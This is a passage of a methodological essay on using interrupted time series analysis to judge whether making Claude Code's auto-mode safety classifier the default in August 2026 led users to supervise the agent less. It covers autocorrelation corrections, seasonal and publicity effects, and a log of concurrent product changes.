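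Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the shape of the effect from existing knowledge before looking at the outcome data. An analyst who tries all six shapes and keeps the most striking result has six chances to mistake random variation for an effect. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 139 of the 153 studies modeled both a jump and a slope change, but only 21 of the 153 explained their choice of model.

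Assuming the wrong shape for the effect can badly distort the result. Suppose write access rises by 3 points for the first four weeks after a launch and then returns to its old path. A model with a jump and a slope change would estimate a jump of about 2.8 points, followed by a steep decline. By week 37 the estimated effect would be −0.8 points, wrongly suggesting that users had become more careful than before the launch. The estimated average over the 12 weeks, 1.0 point, would still be correct, which is a good reason to report it alongside the separate coefficients.

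Some analysts start with the full model and then drop terms that are not statistically significant. Wagner and colleagues describe this as common practice and did it themselves for New Hampshire. In the invented series, it would remove a real change in slope. The estimated change is 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.04, so most analysts would drop it. The simpler model would show a constant effect of about 1.39 points. That is close to the true average, but it hides that the effect was still growing in the last week, which matters to anyone deciding whether to keep the safeguard as it is.

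For Claude Code, the people who turned auto mode on between March and August could help with the choice between a jump and a slope. A jump is plausible if their access settings changed within days of turning it on, and a slope is more likely if the change took months. These early adopters chose the mode, so the size of their response may not carry over to other users, but its timing is still informative.

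### Growing trust looks like a curved trend

People usually come to trust a tool by using it without mishap. If offset develops the same way, it should appear mainly as a slope change. But a trend that was already curving upward before the launch also produces a slope change.

In another invented series, the launch has no effect. Weekly growth rises steadily from about 0.07 points at the start to 0.16 in week 37, perhaps because each new group of users is slightly bolder than the last. The standard model, fitted to this smooth curve, gives a slope change of 0.05, the same as in the main series, and a jump of 0.14.

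The curvature would be hard to detect in the weeks before the launch. Over weeks 0 to 25, the curve stays within about 0.13 points of the best straight line, while the weekly scatter is 0.44 points. A graph would look straight, and a statistical test for curvature would usually find none.

*In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) points out that the slope term can represent a non-linear trend just as well as a changing effect. A squared time term would allow for a curve, but with only 12 weeks after the launch, the regression could hardly separate that term from β3.

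A jump is more convincing than a slope change because few things other than the launch would change the series abruptly in that particular week. The false jump in the curved example is 0.14, which is small compared with the true jump of 1.2 in the main series. An evaluator who finds only a slope change needs evidence from outside the series, such as a group that kept its old default and did not speed up.

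### When neighbouring weeks move together

Ordinary regression treats each week's error as a fresh draw, unrelated to the week before. Real errors tend to persist. If a popular tutorial encourages people to connect their agent to production systems, write access will probably be above the line for several weeks. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and the usual model for it is

*e*(*t*) = ρ·*e*(*t* − 1) + *w*(*t*),

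where *e*(*t*) is the error in week *t*, *w*(*t*) is new random variation, and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring weeks. With ρ = 0.5, half of one week's departure from the line carries over into the next.

Autocorrelation does not push the estimated jump up or down on average, but it makes the estimate less certain than ordinary regression suggests. Ten high weeks in a row may reflect one lucky or unlucky event instead of ten. For the average of a long series, the standard error grows by a factor of

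√((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

which is √3, or about 1.73, when ρ is 0.5. Applied to the invented series, this raises the standard error of the jump from 0.30 to 0.52. The estimate divided by its standard error falls from 4.0 to 2.3.

The √3 rule slightly overstates the standard error for a jump between two short lines. An exact calculation for 26 weeks before and 12 after gives a standard error of about 0.43 and a ratio of 2.8 for the 1.2-point jump. Under both methods, that jump's ratio stays above 2, the usual rough threshold for statistical significance. The ratio for a 0.9-point jump would fall from 3.0 to 2.1 under the exact calculation, just above the threshold, and to 1.7 under the √3 rule, below it.

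An evaluator with 38 weeks of data should plan to correct for autocorrelation whatever a test for it shows. Many analysts correct only if they find it, but the usual test, Durbin–Watson, often misses it in short series. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, ran the test on simulated series. With 48 points and a true autocorrelation of 0.2, it detected the autocorrelation in 7% of the series, wrongly indicated none in 63% and was inconclusive in the rest. With 24 points, it detected even an autocorrelation of 0.8 in only 26% of the series.

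### Four ways to correct for autocorrelation

*Newey–West* keeps the lines from ordinary regression and changes only the standard errors, adjusting them for correlation among the residuals (the gaps between the data and the fitted lines). The analyst has to choose how many weeks apart two residuals can be and still be treated as related.

*Prais–Winsten* estimates ρ from the residuals, then subtracts ρ times the previous week's value from each week's value. With ρ = 0.5, the value for week 27 becomes 13.95 − 0.5 × 13.80 = 7.05. The same subtraction applies to the time variables, and the first week gets a separate adjustment so that it isn't lost. The analyst then refits the regression and repeats the process until the estimate of ρ barely changes.

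Fitted lines follow some of the random movement in the data, so the residuals look less correlated than the true errors. *Restricted maximum likelihood* (REML) reduces the resulting bias in the estimate of ρ by allowing for the coefficients already fitted. Analysts can add the Satterthwaite adjustment, which widens the confidence intervals because the standard error is only an estimate.

*ARIMA* is a family of models that describe how each value or error depends on earlier ones. Here, the software estimates the lines and the error pattern together. The simplest version uses only the previous week's error, and others use errors from several earlier weeks.

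Turner and colleagues compared these methods by simulating 10,000 series for each of 800 combinations of series length, effect size and autocorrelation. Every method estimated the jump and slope change correctly on average, but they all underestimated the autocorrelation, especially in short series. As a result, most of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. Ordinary regression got worse as correlated series grew longer.

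Bottomley and colleagues ran a smaller simulation in which errors could stay correlated for up to three periods. They preferred Prais–Winsten, partly because it requires fewer decisions from the analyst. The last column below shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect in their series of up to 50 points.

| Method | Turner and colleagues' simulation | Coverage in Bottomley and colleagues |
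|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | Preferred for about 12 points or fewer | 84.3% |
| Newey–West | Coverage mostly below 90% | 74.3% |
| Prais–Winsten | Standard errors too small, but better in longer series | 88.0% |
| ARIMA | A reasonable substitute when REML fails to produce an estimate | 80.8% |
| REML | Preferred for longer series | Not in the main comparison |

The studies disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Bottomley and colleagues left REML out of their main comparison, but they too recommend considering it, with the Satterthwaite adjustment, for series under 20 points. In the simulation by Turner and colleagues, that combination reached at least 95% coverage for correlated series of more than 30 points, but it gave wider intervals and was more likely to miss a real effect.

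The choice of method matters with real data too. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) re-analysed 190 published public health series. The six methods included ordinary regression, and REML with and without the adjustment counted as two. Depending on which two methods were compared, they disagreed on whether the jump was statistically significant in 3% to 21% of series, and on whether the slope change was significant in 6% to 25%.

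Standard errors could differ greatly between methods. For the level change, ARIMA's standard errors should fall between 61% smaller and 460% larger than Newey–West's in about 95% of series. Estimates of autocorrelation also differed, with a median of 0.20 for REML, 0.05 for Prais–Winsten and 0.04 for ARIMA. In series with at least 100 points, the medians were much closer, at 0.23 for REML and 0.19 for the other two, which suggests that Prais–Winsten and ARIMA underestimate autocorrelation in shorter series.

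In the simulation paper, Turner and colleagues apply all six methods to one hospital's infection rate before and after it began cleaning rooms with bleach. The methods gave similar estimates of the drop, between 0.37 and 0.44 infections per 1,000 patient-days. But the *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the cleaning had no effect, ranged from 0.002 with Newey–West to 0.095 with adjusted REML. A hospital that wanted good news could therefore have chosen a method that made the drop statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

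For 38 weeks of data, REML with the Satterthwaite adjustment is a sensible main analysis, with Prais–Winsten as a check. Turner and colleagues simulated only series with equal numbers of points on each side of the interruption, so their coverage figures may not hold exactly for 26 weeks before and 12 after. The evaluator should write down the choice of method before seeing any post-launch data. The 190 series came from 200 studies, none of which reported having published a protocol.

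### Percentages near their limits and uneven weeks

A straight line fitted to a percentage can run below 0% or above 100%, which are impossible values. *Reported clinical breast examination activity in Bangladesh, 2019–2025*, a study of monthly screening counts, warns that its linear model can produce fitted values below zero. For coding agents, the upper limit is the more obvious problem. If users already approve 97% of permission prompts, that rate can rise by only 3 percentage points, however careless they become.

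The usual remedy is to model the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the percentage written as a fraction. Equal steps on this scale correspond to fewer percentage points near 0% and 100%. The step that raises a share from 50% to 55% would raise a share of 95% only to about 95.9%. After fitting the lines, the analyst converts the results back to percentages, because readers can't easily judge a change in log-odds.

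The choice of scale affects the counterfactual even when the share seems far from 0% and 100%. In the invented series, the share rises from 10.0% in week 0 to 12.5% in week 25. A straight line through those two values reaches 13.7% in week 37 on the percentage scale and 13.9% on the log-odds scale, so using log-odds lowers that week's estimated effect from 1.75 percentage points to about 1.6. The evaluator could not tell from the pre-launch data which scale is right, and so should choose one in advance and report the other as a check.

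Weeks with few sessions also give noisier percentages than busy ones. Weighted regression can give them less influence, though only two studies in the survey by Zhang and colleagues used it. Weighting each week by its number of sessions gives busy weeks too much influence, because events that affect all users add the same noise to quiet and busy weeks. If those events move the share in the invented example by 0.44 points in a typical week, a week with 40,000 sessions should get about 1.4 times the weight of a week with 10,000, not four times.

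### Why millions of sessions do not replace weeks

The next table shows how much extra sessions help. The calculation keeps the 0.44 points of weekly movement common to all users and adds the sampling error for a share of 12.5%. Only the sampling error shrinks as sessions increase. The calculation assumes that sessions are independent of one another and that weeks are too.

| Sessions per week | Sampling error | Total weekly scatter | Standard error of the jump |
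|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05 points | 1.13 points | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 points | 0.55 points | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 points | 0.45 points | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 points | 0.44 points | 0.30 |

Going from 1,000 sessions to 100,000 makes the estimate far more precise, but going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 barely improves it further. The table also shows why the minimum of 100 observations per period that Wagner and colleagues suggest is too low here. With 100 sessions a week, sampling error alone would be about 3.3 points, well above the jump.

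An analyst who treats every session as independent evidence about the launch can get a result that looks very strong but is meaningless. With a million sessions a week, the jump would have a standard error of 0.02 and a ratio to that error above 50, because the calculation would treat a shock shared across one week's sessions as a million separate decisions.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) faced the same limit in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, which studied the release of ChatGPT, another launch without random assignment. They collected 1.8 million questions and 2.5 million answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. For the regression, they converted these into weekly values for each group of users over two years, or about 104 points per group. Fitting separate lines to each group was still worthwhile because the groups moved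 in different directions. People who had mostly asked questions began posting more answers, while those who had mostly answered posted fewer.

Recommendations for the minimum number of time points vary. Wagner and colleagues repeat a rule of 12 points on each side but note that it isn't based on a calculation of statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. In the simulation paper, Turner and colleagues recommend at least 24 points in total. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses during school closures, argues that even a few points can be enough but adds that non-linear trends make the design difficult to use. A large effect in a stable series can be detected with fewer weeks of data, but offset may be small or the series unstable.

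Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, calculated the smallest effects a study would detect 80% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring periods, the jump had to be about 3 times the random variation with 20 periods and 2.5 times with 50. The invented jump is about 2.7 times the weekly random variation, so 38 weeks is roughly the minimum for detecting it. Linden used Newey–West standard errors, which tend to be too small, so the true minimum is probably higher. Studies with 10 periods gave unreliable results throughout.

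The slope change takes longer to detect. With 12 weeks of data after the launch and no autocorrelation, the invented slope change of 0.05 is only 1.3 times its standard error. With 24 weeks, that ratio would rise to about 2.9. An evaluator who expects trust to build slowly should plan for around six months of data after the launch, or longer if neighbouring weeks are correlated.

Using daily instead of weekly data would turn 38 points into 266 without adding seven times the information, because neighbouring days share most of the same shocks. The model would also have to account for differences between weekdays and weekends. Daily data are more useful for examining the days around the launch.

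Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that adding older weeks also has a drawback, because the earlier trend may no longer describe current behaviour. For Claude Code, the 26 weeks before 14 August start on 13 February, nearly six weeks before auto mode first became available. A line fitted to the whole period would mix weeks when nobody could choose auto mode with weeks when a growing number of people could. Starting after the March preview would leave about 20 weeks, giving a more relevant trend but a less precise estimate of it.

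## Seasons, publicity and early reactions

The 26 weeks before 14 August 2026 start in mid-February, and the 12 weeks after it end in early November. The regression line is fitted to the earlier period, which includes no autumn data. If people use coding agents differently when they come back from holiday, the difference will look like an effect of the launch. Anthropic also announced the new default a week ahead, and the launch made the news, so users had other reasons to change their behaviour around that date.

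### How agent use follows the calendar

The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, was the first to draw on conversations from every day. It reports that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends in Anthropic's chat apps and in Cowork, its agent for office work (Anthropic, 2026). Personal use of Claude Code also rises at weekends, but from a lower share. Claude Code users then do less backend architecture, API debugging and data storage, and more agent design, trading and gaming. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weekend shift in 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, where programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends.

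A public holiday can change a week's average even if users are no more or less careful than before, because they behave that day much as they would on a Sunday. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users grant production access in 14% of weekday sessions and 8% of weekend sessions, with the same number of sessions every day. The average is 12.3% in a normal week and 11.4% in a week with a Monday holiday.

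Some of this comes from who is working rather than from people being more relaxed. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) examined GitHub Copilot when it mainly suggested code as developers typed. Users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% in weekday working hours. But people who normally coded only during the week accepted fewer suggestions on the rare weekends when they worked.

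The return from a long holiday can affect a measure for weeks. In its February study of autonomy, Anthropic tracked the length that only one in a thousand Claude Code turns exceeded. It rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January. The researchers suggested that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks. They also noted that the user base had doubled in those weeks, and thought a combination of causes was most likely. An evaluator studying a safeguard launched in mid-January could easily have mistaken the decline for growing caution among users.

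A return to work in September might shorten the longest turns in the same way, but it would probably raise the share of sessions with production access, because people have production systems at work and seldom at home. Students returning to school could lower that share. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that US messages about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million a week during the school year and stay above 180 million in summer. If students also bring coursework to a coding agent in September, they add sessions that rarely involve a production system. The net effect of September is hard to guess without data.

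### What September does to the invented series

Let week 26 of the invented series be the week of 14 August, and suppose that the return to work raises write access by 0.6 points from week 29 onwards. Week 29 would then contain Labor Day, the US holiday that traditionally ends the summer. The rise is present in 9 of the 12 weeks after the launch, so it adds

0.6 × 9/12 = 0.45 points

to the average effect. Subtracting it reduces the estimate from 1.475 points to 1.025. Nearly a third of the apparent effect was September.

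Ignoring the season distorts the estimated slope change proportionally more than the jump. The regression fits its second line through three ordinary weeks followed by nine raised ones, so the line tilts upwards. The return to work adds about 0.14 to the estimated jump of 1.2 and about 0.057 to the estimated slope change of 0.05, so correcting for the season leaves almost no slope change. Without that correction, an analyst could mistake people returning from holiday for trust building week by week.

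### What each correction needs

Weekly totals remove the difference between weekdays and weekends, even when that difference changes, because every week has five weekdays and two weekend days. Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks pull requests marked as the work of coding agents on public GitHub, reported that Claude Code's weekend volume was 10.5% below its weekday volume between 11 May and 26 August. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), with data to the end of October, shows that Claude Code's volume barely dips at weekends, while the volume for GitHub's Copilot agent still falls by 22%. A daily model with a weekend correction estimated before the launch would have applied the wrong correction to Claude Code in the autumn.

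Seven-day rolling averages, which Anthropic used in its February study, also smooth out weekends, but they mix days from before and after a launch. An average of the seven days ending on 17 August covers three days before the launch and four after it. Using separate weeks that start on the launch date avoids this.

A holiday indicator is a variable that equals 1 in holiday weeks and 0 in all others. Similar variables can account for other disruptions. *Impacts of new cycle infrastructure on cycling levels in two French cities* gave a transport strike in Paris its own terms in the model. But an indicator is useful only if there are similar weeks before the launch. Labor Day occurs only once in the 38 weeks, after the launch, so an indicator for it alone would have the same effect as dropping that week from the data. The evaluator could instead use one indicator for all US public holidays and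 estimate it partly from Memorial Day in May and Independence Day in July, which assumes that the three holidays have similar effects.

For a pattern that unfolds over the whole year, analysts often add a sine and a cosine term:

season(*t*) = γ1·sin(2π*t*/52) + γ2·cos(2π*t*/52).

Together, the sine and cosine terms make a smooth wave that repeats every 52 weeks, and the regression estimates its height and timing. A second pair, with 4π in place of 2π, allows two peaks a year. Lopez Bernal and colleagues added such terms to their analysis of Italy's 2005 smoking ban, which had three full years of data from before the ban. The estimated fall in heart-attack admissions changed little, from 10.6% to 11.5%, though its confidence interval widened. *Paediatric outpatient antibiotic utilization patterns and use of healthcare services* used two pairs with 26 months of data from before the Covid-19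 pandemic.

Adding one pair of seasonal terms to the model of the invented 26-week series raises the standard error of the jump from 0.30 to 0.40 and that of the 12-week average from 0.27 to about 1.1, again assuming independent weekly scatter of 0.44 points. An average effect of 1.475 is then no longer distinguishable from zero. The average loses more precision than the jump because part of a slow seasonal wave looks very much like a gradual rise but can't easily be mistaken for a sudden one.

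No choice of seasonal term gets around the underlying problem, which is that

observed value = trend + season + effect + error,

and in weeks 26 to 37 the season and the effect always appear together. An analyst can add half a point to one, take it from the other and fit the data equally well. The sine and cosine pair gives an answer only because of its shape. A single yearly wave makes every week the exact opposite of the week half a year earlier, so autumn has to mirror spring. There is no reason why people's use of production systems in September should be the reverse of their use in March, and a series with under a full year of history cannot test the assumption.

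Subtracting last year's pattern avoids that assumption, but works only if last year resembled this one. The AI researcher François Chollet told Fortune (2023) that work and school apps show summer dips only once they are mature, because rapid adoption outweighs the seasonal effect until then. It is just as easy to mistake growth for a seasonal effect. TechRadar (2025) reported that ChatGPT use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, rose from an average of 36.7 billion tokens a day in June 2025 to 78.3 billion on 18 September, and linked the surge to the return to school. However, this compares a month's average with a single record day, and AI use was already growing.

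Claude Code's own data from autumn 2025 has the same weakness. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic (2026) notes that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025, so a large share of the people using these tools in September 2026 were not using them a year earlier.

Even if last year's seasonal change repeated exactly, correcting for it would add noise, because its size is itself an estimate. Suppose the 0.6 points came from the same 12 weeks of 2025, three before the return to work and nine after it, with the same weekly scatter and a known trend. Its standard error would be about 0.29, and correcting for it would raise the standard error of the average effect from 0.27 to about 0.35. The corrected effect of 1.025 would be about 3 times its standard error, compared with 5.5 times for the uncorrected effect.

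Comparing countries may be a better way to estimate seasonal effects than using a single past autumn. Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026. A footnote reports a drop of 5 points in countries where school was in session and 12 points where most students were on a break. The 7-point difference is a rough estimate of the holiday effect. The other 5 points need a different explanation, such as the casual users who were signing up at the time.

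The August switch allows a similar check because it reached every country on the same day, but long holidays fall at different times in different countries. Much of France is away in August, while most Australians take their long break around January. If the estimated effect is about the same in both countries, people returning to work after the holidays can't explain much of it.

### How publicity changes who is using the agent

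News of a launch attracts new users and prompts existing ones to experiment. The sample week for *Learning curves* coincided with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought many first-time users. In that report, 44% of the newest users' conversations were about personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier.

New users can hide increased risk-taking by established users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that established users grant production access in 13% of their sessions and newcomers in 5%. If coverage of the launch brings in newcomers who account for a tenth of all sessions, the overall share falls from 13% to 12.2%. If the established users' share also rose by nearly 0.9 points, the overall share would stay at 13%.

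Following only accounts that were active before the 7 August announcement excludes newcomers. This also matters over longer periods. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) shows that among users of Bing Copilot, an earlier Microsoft assistant, population-wide trends reflected differences between people who had started at different times, not changes in how individuals used it.

Members of a fixed group gain experience every week, which is a drawback because experienced Claude Code users let more actions through without approval. An evaluator can estimate this drift from an earlier group, for example by following accounts active before 7 May for the 12 weeks after that date.

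### When the news is part of the treatment

Publicity can also cause offset directly. In its announcement, Anthropic told users that auto mode had caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers in the tester study, and Hall repeated the figures on the day of the switch. Both articles also recommended human review for production changes, but a developer who remembers only the comparison may stop watching the agent before the classifier has ever blocked anything. The resulting risk is as real as if the developer had learned to trust the classifier from experience, so an analyst who removes all effects of publicity from the estimate will leave out some real offset.

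The evaluator therefore has to decide which effect to estimate, and that depends on the decision at hand.

| Effect | What it includes | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| The launch as a whole | The classifier, the new default, the news, the notice inside the product and any trial use | Whether this launch reduced harm, and whether to repeat it for other customers with a similar announcement |
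| The safeguard once the news has faded | The classifier and the new default, with whatever users learn from working with them | Whether to keep the default next year |
| The news alone | The message that the agent is now safer, without a change of setting | How to word announcements and notices |

Switching the default back after the launch would remove the classifier, but users who had come to believe the agent was safe might keep believing it and click through the old prompts faster than they did before the launch.

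### Separating the news from the safeguard

One way to model short-lived attention is a term that starts at 1 in the launch week and shrinks by a fixed proportion each week. Suppose news raises write access by 0.8 points in week 26 and the increase halves every week. This adds only 0.13 points to the 12-week average, but a regression without a publicity term would overestimate the jump by about 0.41 points and underestimate the slope change by about 0.05, which is the whole slope change in the invented series. Fading news can therefore hide growing trust, whereas a return to work can be mistaken for it.

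The evaluator should fix the rate of fading in advance, since 12 weeks of data contain little information about it. If users take more risks for two weeks because auto mode is new to them, the fading term will absorb that increase too, so it can't separate the effect of news from the effect of novelty.

Weekly counts of searches or news stories can replace the assumed curve. But if the count's coefficient is estimated only from the weeks after the launch, the count will tend to absorb any effect that is strongest in the first weeks. It is better to estimate users' response to coverage using earlier events, such as the preview of auto mode on 24 March. However, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026), the company doubled usage limits outside weekday peak hours from 13 to 28 March, including in Claude Code, so any increase in use in those weeks may not have come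 from the news.

People who were already using auto mode by 6 August are another comparison group. The new default made no practical difference to them, but they could read the same articles. If they also started granting more access after the announcement, news or the season is a more likely cause than the new default. But they had chosen the mode themselves, and may already have trusted it so much that an article would make no difference.

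Comparing users who saw the in-product notice with those who did not would not isolate the notice's effect. Anthropic planned the notice for people who had not set a default, the same people whose sessions would switch automatically. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the notice, the switch, or existing differences between people who never change their settings and people who do.

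Restricting the comparison to people due to receive the notice doesn't help much. Someone who opens Claude Code every day will see the notice almost at once, while an occasional user may not see it until September, so heavy users end up being compared with light users. Users who have not opened the product since the launch have no sessions to measure.

A firm could solve this by randomly varying the notice. Half the users might read that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people do, and the other half might read only that the default has changed and how to change it back. Everyone would still get the safeguard, so the usual objection to a control group would not apply. The experiment would measure the effect of the notice's wording, but not the effect of coverage elsewhere.

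### The week between announcement and switch

Users had seven days to react before the default changed. From 7 August, people on the affected plans could turn on auto mode without paying for the classifier's tokens, so anyone who noticed had little reason to wait. Those seven days are week 25 of the invented series, the last week of the baseline.

Suppose early adopters raise write access by 1 point in the week before the switch. Because that week is the last one on the first line, the higher value tilts the line upwards more than it would in any earlier week. The projected counterfactual is then too high in every later week, which lowers the estimated jump from 1.2 points to about 1.05 and the average effect from 1.475 to about 1.27. Simply comparing the week before the switch with the week after it would underestimate the change by the full 1 point.

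An early reaction can also make the estimate too high. If people postpone risky jobs until the new default arrives, the value for week 25 is too low. A fall of 1 point in that week would raise the estimated average effect to about 1.68. The postponed jobs would then raise the observed values after the launch, exaggerating the effect further.

Week 25 was the only week before the switch in which auto mode was both optional and free of the extra charge on these plans. It would have been unusually useful for estimating what would have happened if auto mode had stayed optional, but the switch had already been announced. Nobody can tell which users turned auto mode on because of the price and which because they knew it was about to become the default.

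Ending the baseline on 6 August is safest. In the invented series, dropping week 25 raises the standard error of the jump only from 0.30 to 0.31. Customers on Amazon Bedrock and the other outside cloud platforms had longer to prepare, because the same announcement told them that their default would probably change within about a month, and the switch came seven weeks later. A baseline for their September change should therefore also stop at 6 August.

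A transition window extends this idea to the weeks after the launch, when some users have not yet updated and the news is still fresh. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise defining the implementation period clearly so that the analysis can treat it separately. For Claude Code, a window from 7 to 27 August would cover the announcement week and the first two weeks of the new default. The regression can omit those three weeks or give each its own indicator, with the same result for the remaining weeks. Analysts can base the window's length on records of software updates and displayed notices. Basing it on the outcome would let them keep moving the boundary until the effect looked right.

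Leaving out the weeks with the most publicity also makes the estimate depend more on September. The estimate now describes weeks 28 to 37, when the average effect in the invented series is 1.525 points, with a standard error of 0.30 instead of 0.27. Nine of those ten weeks come after the return to work, so the seasonal correction grows from 0.45 to 0.54 points and leaves an effect of 0.985 points.

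## Other product changes in the same weeks

After the correction for September, the average effect in the invented series is 1.025 points, which still includes the effect of anything else the company changed around week 26. Claude Code's changelog has dozens of entries for the days around 14 August 2026, and several of those changes could lead people to delegate more, whatever they thought of the classifier.

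### Why a regression cannot divide one jump

Suppose a new model reaches every user on the same day as the safeguard. An analyst might give each change its own term:

*Y*(*t*) = β0 + β1·*t* + β2·*D*(*t*) + γ·*M*(*t*) + error,

where *M* switches from 0 to 1 when the model comes out, as *D* does when the safeguard launches. If the dates coincide, *D* and *M* are the same column of numbers, and only the sum β2 + γ affects the fit. A jump of 1.2 points could be all safeguard, or 0.6 from each, or 2.0 from the safeguard and −0.8 from the model. These fit the data equally well, and a million more sessions would not change that. Many statistics programs simply drop one of the two terms. The other coefficient then contains the whole jump, and an analyst who misses the warning will credit it to one change.

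A short gap between the launch and another product change only partly helps to separate their effects. In the invented series, with independent weekly scatter of 0.44 points and one change of slope at the launch, the standard error of the launch jump is 0.30. If a second change follows one week later and gets its own jump, the standard error of the launch jump rises to 0.47, because week 26 is the only week with the launch but not the second change. The second jump has a standard error of 0.52. With four weeks between the changes, the standard errors are 0.30 for the launch jump and 0.47 for the second.

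When weeks start on Fridays, the Claude Code changes of 17 and 19 August fall in the same week as the switch to auto mode, so weekly data can't separate their effects from the switch's by date.

### A log for August 2026

The log should start at the beginning of the baseline, because a change in the last weeks before launch also changes the slope of the projection. Each entry should give the date, the software version, who received the change, how they could refuse it, if at all, and which measure it could affect and in which direction. The evaluator should write down the expected directions before looking at the outcome, because with dozens of entries it is easy to find a cause for almost any rise afterwards.

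Most of the entries below come from Anthropic's changelog. The list omits changes that could hardly matter here, such as a spellchecker. A subagent is a helper agent that Claude starts for part of a task.

| Date | Change | Who received it | What it could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 released | All platforms; default model on Max | Task risk and run length up, interruptions down |
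| 7 August | Limit of 200 subagents per session removed | Users who updated | Agent work in very long sessions, up |
| 10 August | Planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5 cancelled | Customers who pay by the token | Delegation, up if they had planned to cut back |
| 11 August | Claude may overwrite files it has not read in that session | Users of newer models | Risk of the agent's actions, up; users' requests, unchanged |
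| 13 August | Forked subagents on by default, and most subagents run in the background | Interactive sessions | Parallel work up, interruptions probably down |
| 13 August | Stricter permission checks on commands that take input from a file | Users who updated | Prompts or classifier checks, up until the reversal a day later |
| 14 August | Task-tracking tools withdrawn | Users of Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and newer models | Tool calls per session, down |
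| 17 August | Sessions continue by themselves when a usage limit resets | Subscribers with claude.ai limits | Unattended work, up |
| 19 August | Classifier gets the defaults used on the Claude API | Auto mode users on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, or with telemetry off | Blocked actions, either way |
| 26 August | Prompts for shell commands begin to suggest auto mode | Anyone still seeing those prompts | Sessions in auto mode, up |
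| 28 August | Opus 5 becomes the default model | Seat-based Enterprise customers | As on 24 July |
| 1 September | Project settings can no longer start a session in bypass mode | Users who relied on such settings | Bypass sessions, down |
| 14 September | Weekly usage limits fall | Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise | Total agent work, down |

Opus 5 is the most serious alternative to auto mode as an explanation for riskier delegation. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, reported its release on 24 July, three weeks before the switch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* lists it at the same price as Opus 4.8 and describes it as more proactive and better at checking its own work. One early customer had given it work that the team would normally have split into much smaller pieces. Another said its judgement lets the team "trust it with less oversight". Companies choose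 such testimonials to sell products, so they are weak evidence about typical users, but they describe people supervising less because of a model rather than a safeguard.

A product may change on a different date from the one in its changelog. The entry for 13 August lists background running as the default for most subagents, but an entry for 1 July had already announced background running by default, following a gradual rollout. The evaluator should plot the weekly share of subagents that ran in the background to see when it changed. Other entries, such as those for 22 and 23 August, list only bug fixes and reliability improvements. An evaluator inside the company can use its release records, which should also cover features switched on remotely.

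### Limits and prices that moved, or were expected to

Anthropic repeatedly changed its usage limits, which cap how much work subscribers can hand over. Its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced in May that the five-hour limits for Claude Code would double. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), the company then raised the weekly limits by 50% from 13 May, with an end date of 31 August. But Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits*, published on 29 August, reports that a permanent 25% increase would replace the promotion on 14 September. That would be a cut of about 17%, from 150% of the old limit to 125%.

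The cut in capacity should reduce agent work, but it could still raise the *share* of sessions with production access. In an invented example, 14 of a user's 100 sessions involve production systems. If the user drops 17 hobby sessions to stay within the new limit, the share rises from 14% to 16.9%, even though the number of production sessions hasn't changed. The cut also came a week after Labor Day, so its effect is hard to separate from that of people returning to work.

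The log should also include changes that users expected, even if they never happened. According to Notebookcheck, Anthropic had postponed the end of the promotion four times. One of the abandoned deadlines, 19 August, fell in the first week of the new default. People who expected their limit to drop that night had a reason to rush through large jobs, even though the limit didn't change.

In the original June version of *Claude Sonnet 5*, Anthropic planned to raise the model's price on 1 September from an introductory $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens to $3 and $15. Anthropic edited the text on 10 August to make the introductory price permanent. An analyst using the June version would account for a price rise that never happened.

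Changes at other companies matter if they lead people to switch agents. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI had restored a five-hour limit on its Codex agent a few days earlier. Some heavy Codex users may have moved part of their work to Claude Code, which would change Claude Code's average even if nobody changed how they supervise an agent. Following a fixed group of accounts only partly solves this problem, since many developers already have accounts with both.

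Any comparison product needs its own log of changes. For example, Claude Cowork had doubled five-hour limits until 5 August, according to a support page from Anthropic (2026), so its usage could have fallen just before the announcement of auto mode for reasons unrelated to Claude Code.

### When only the counting changes

Changes to logging can produce a sudden jump in the data, often sharper than one caused by a real change in behavior, because they affect every record from the moment a user updates. Anthropic's monitoring documentation, which covers the data that customers export to their own systems, lists several such changes. The company's internal records may be affected by others.

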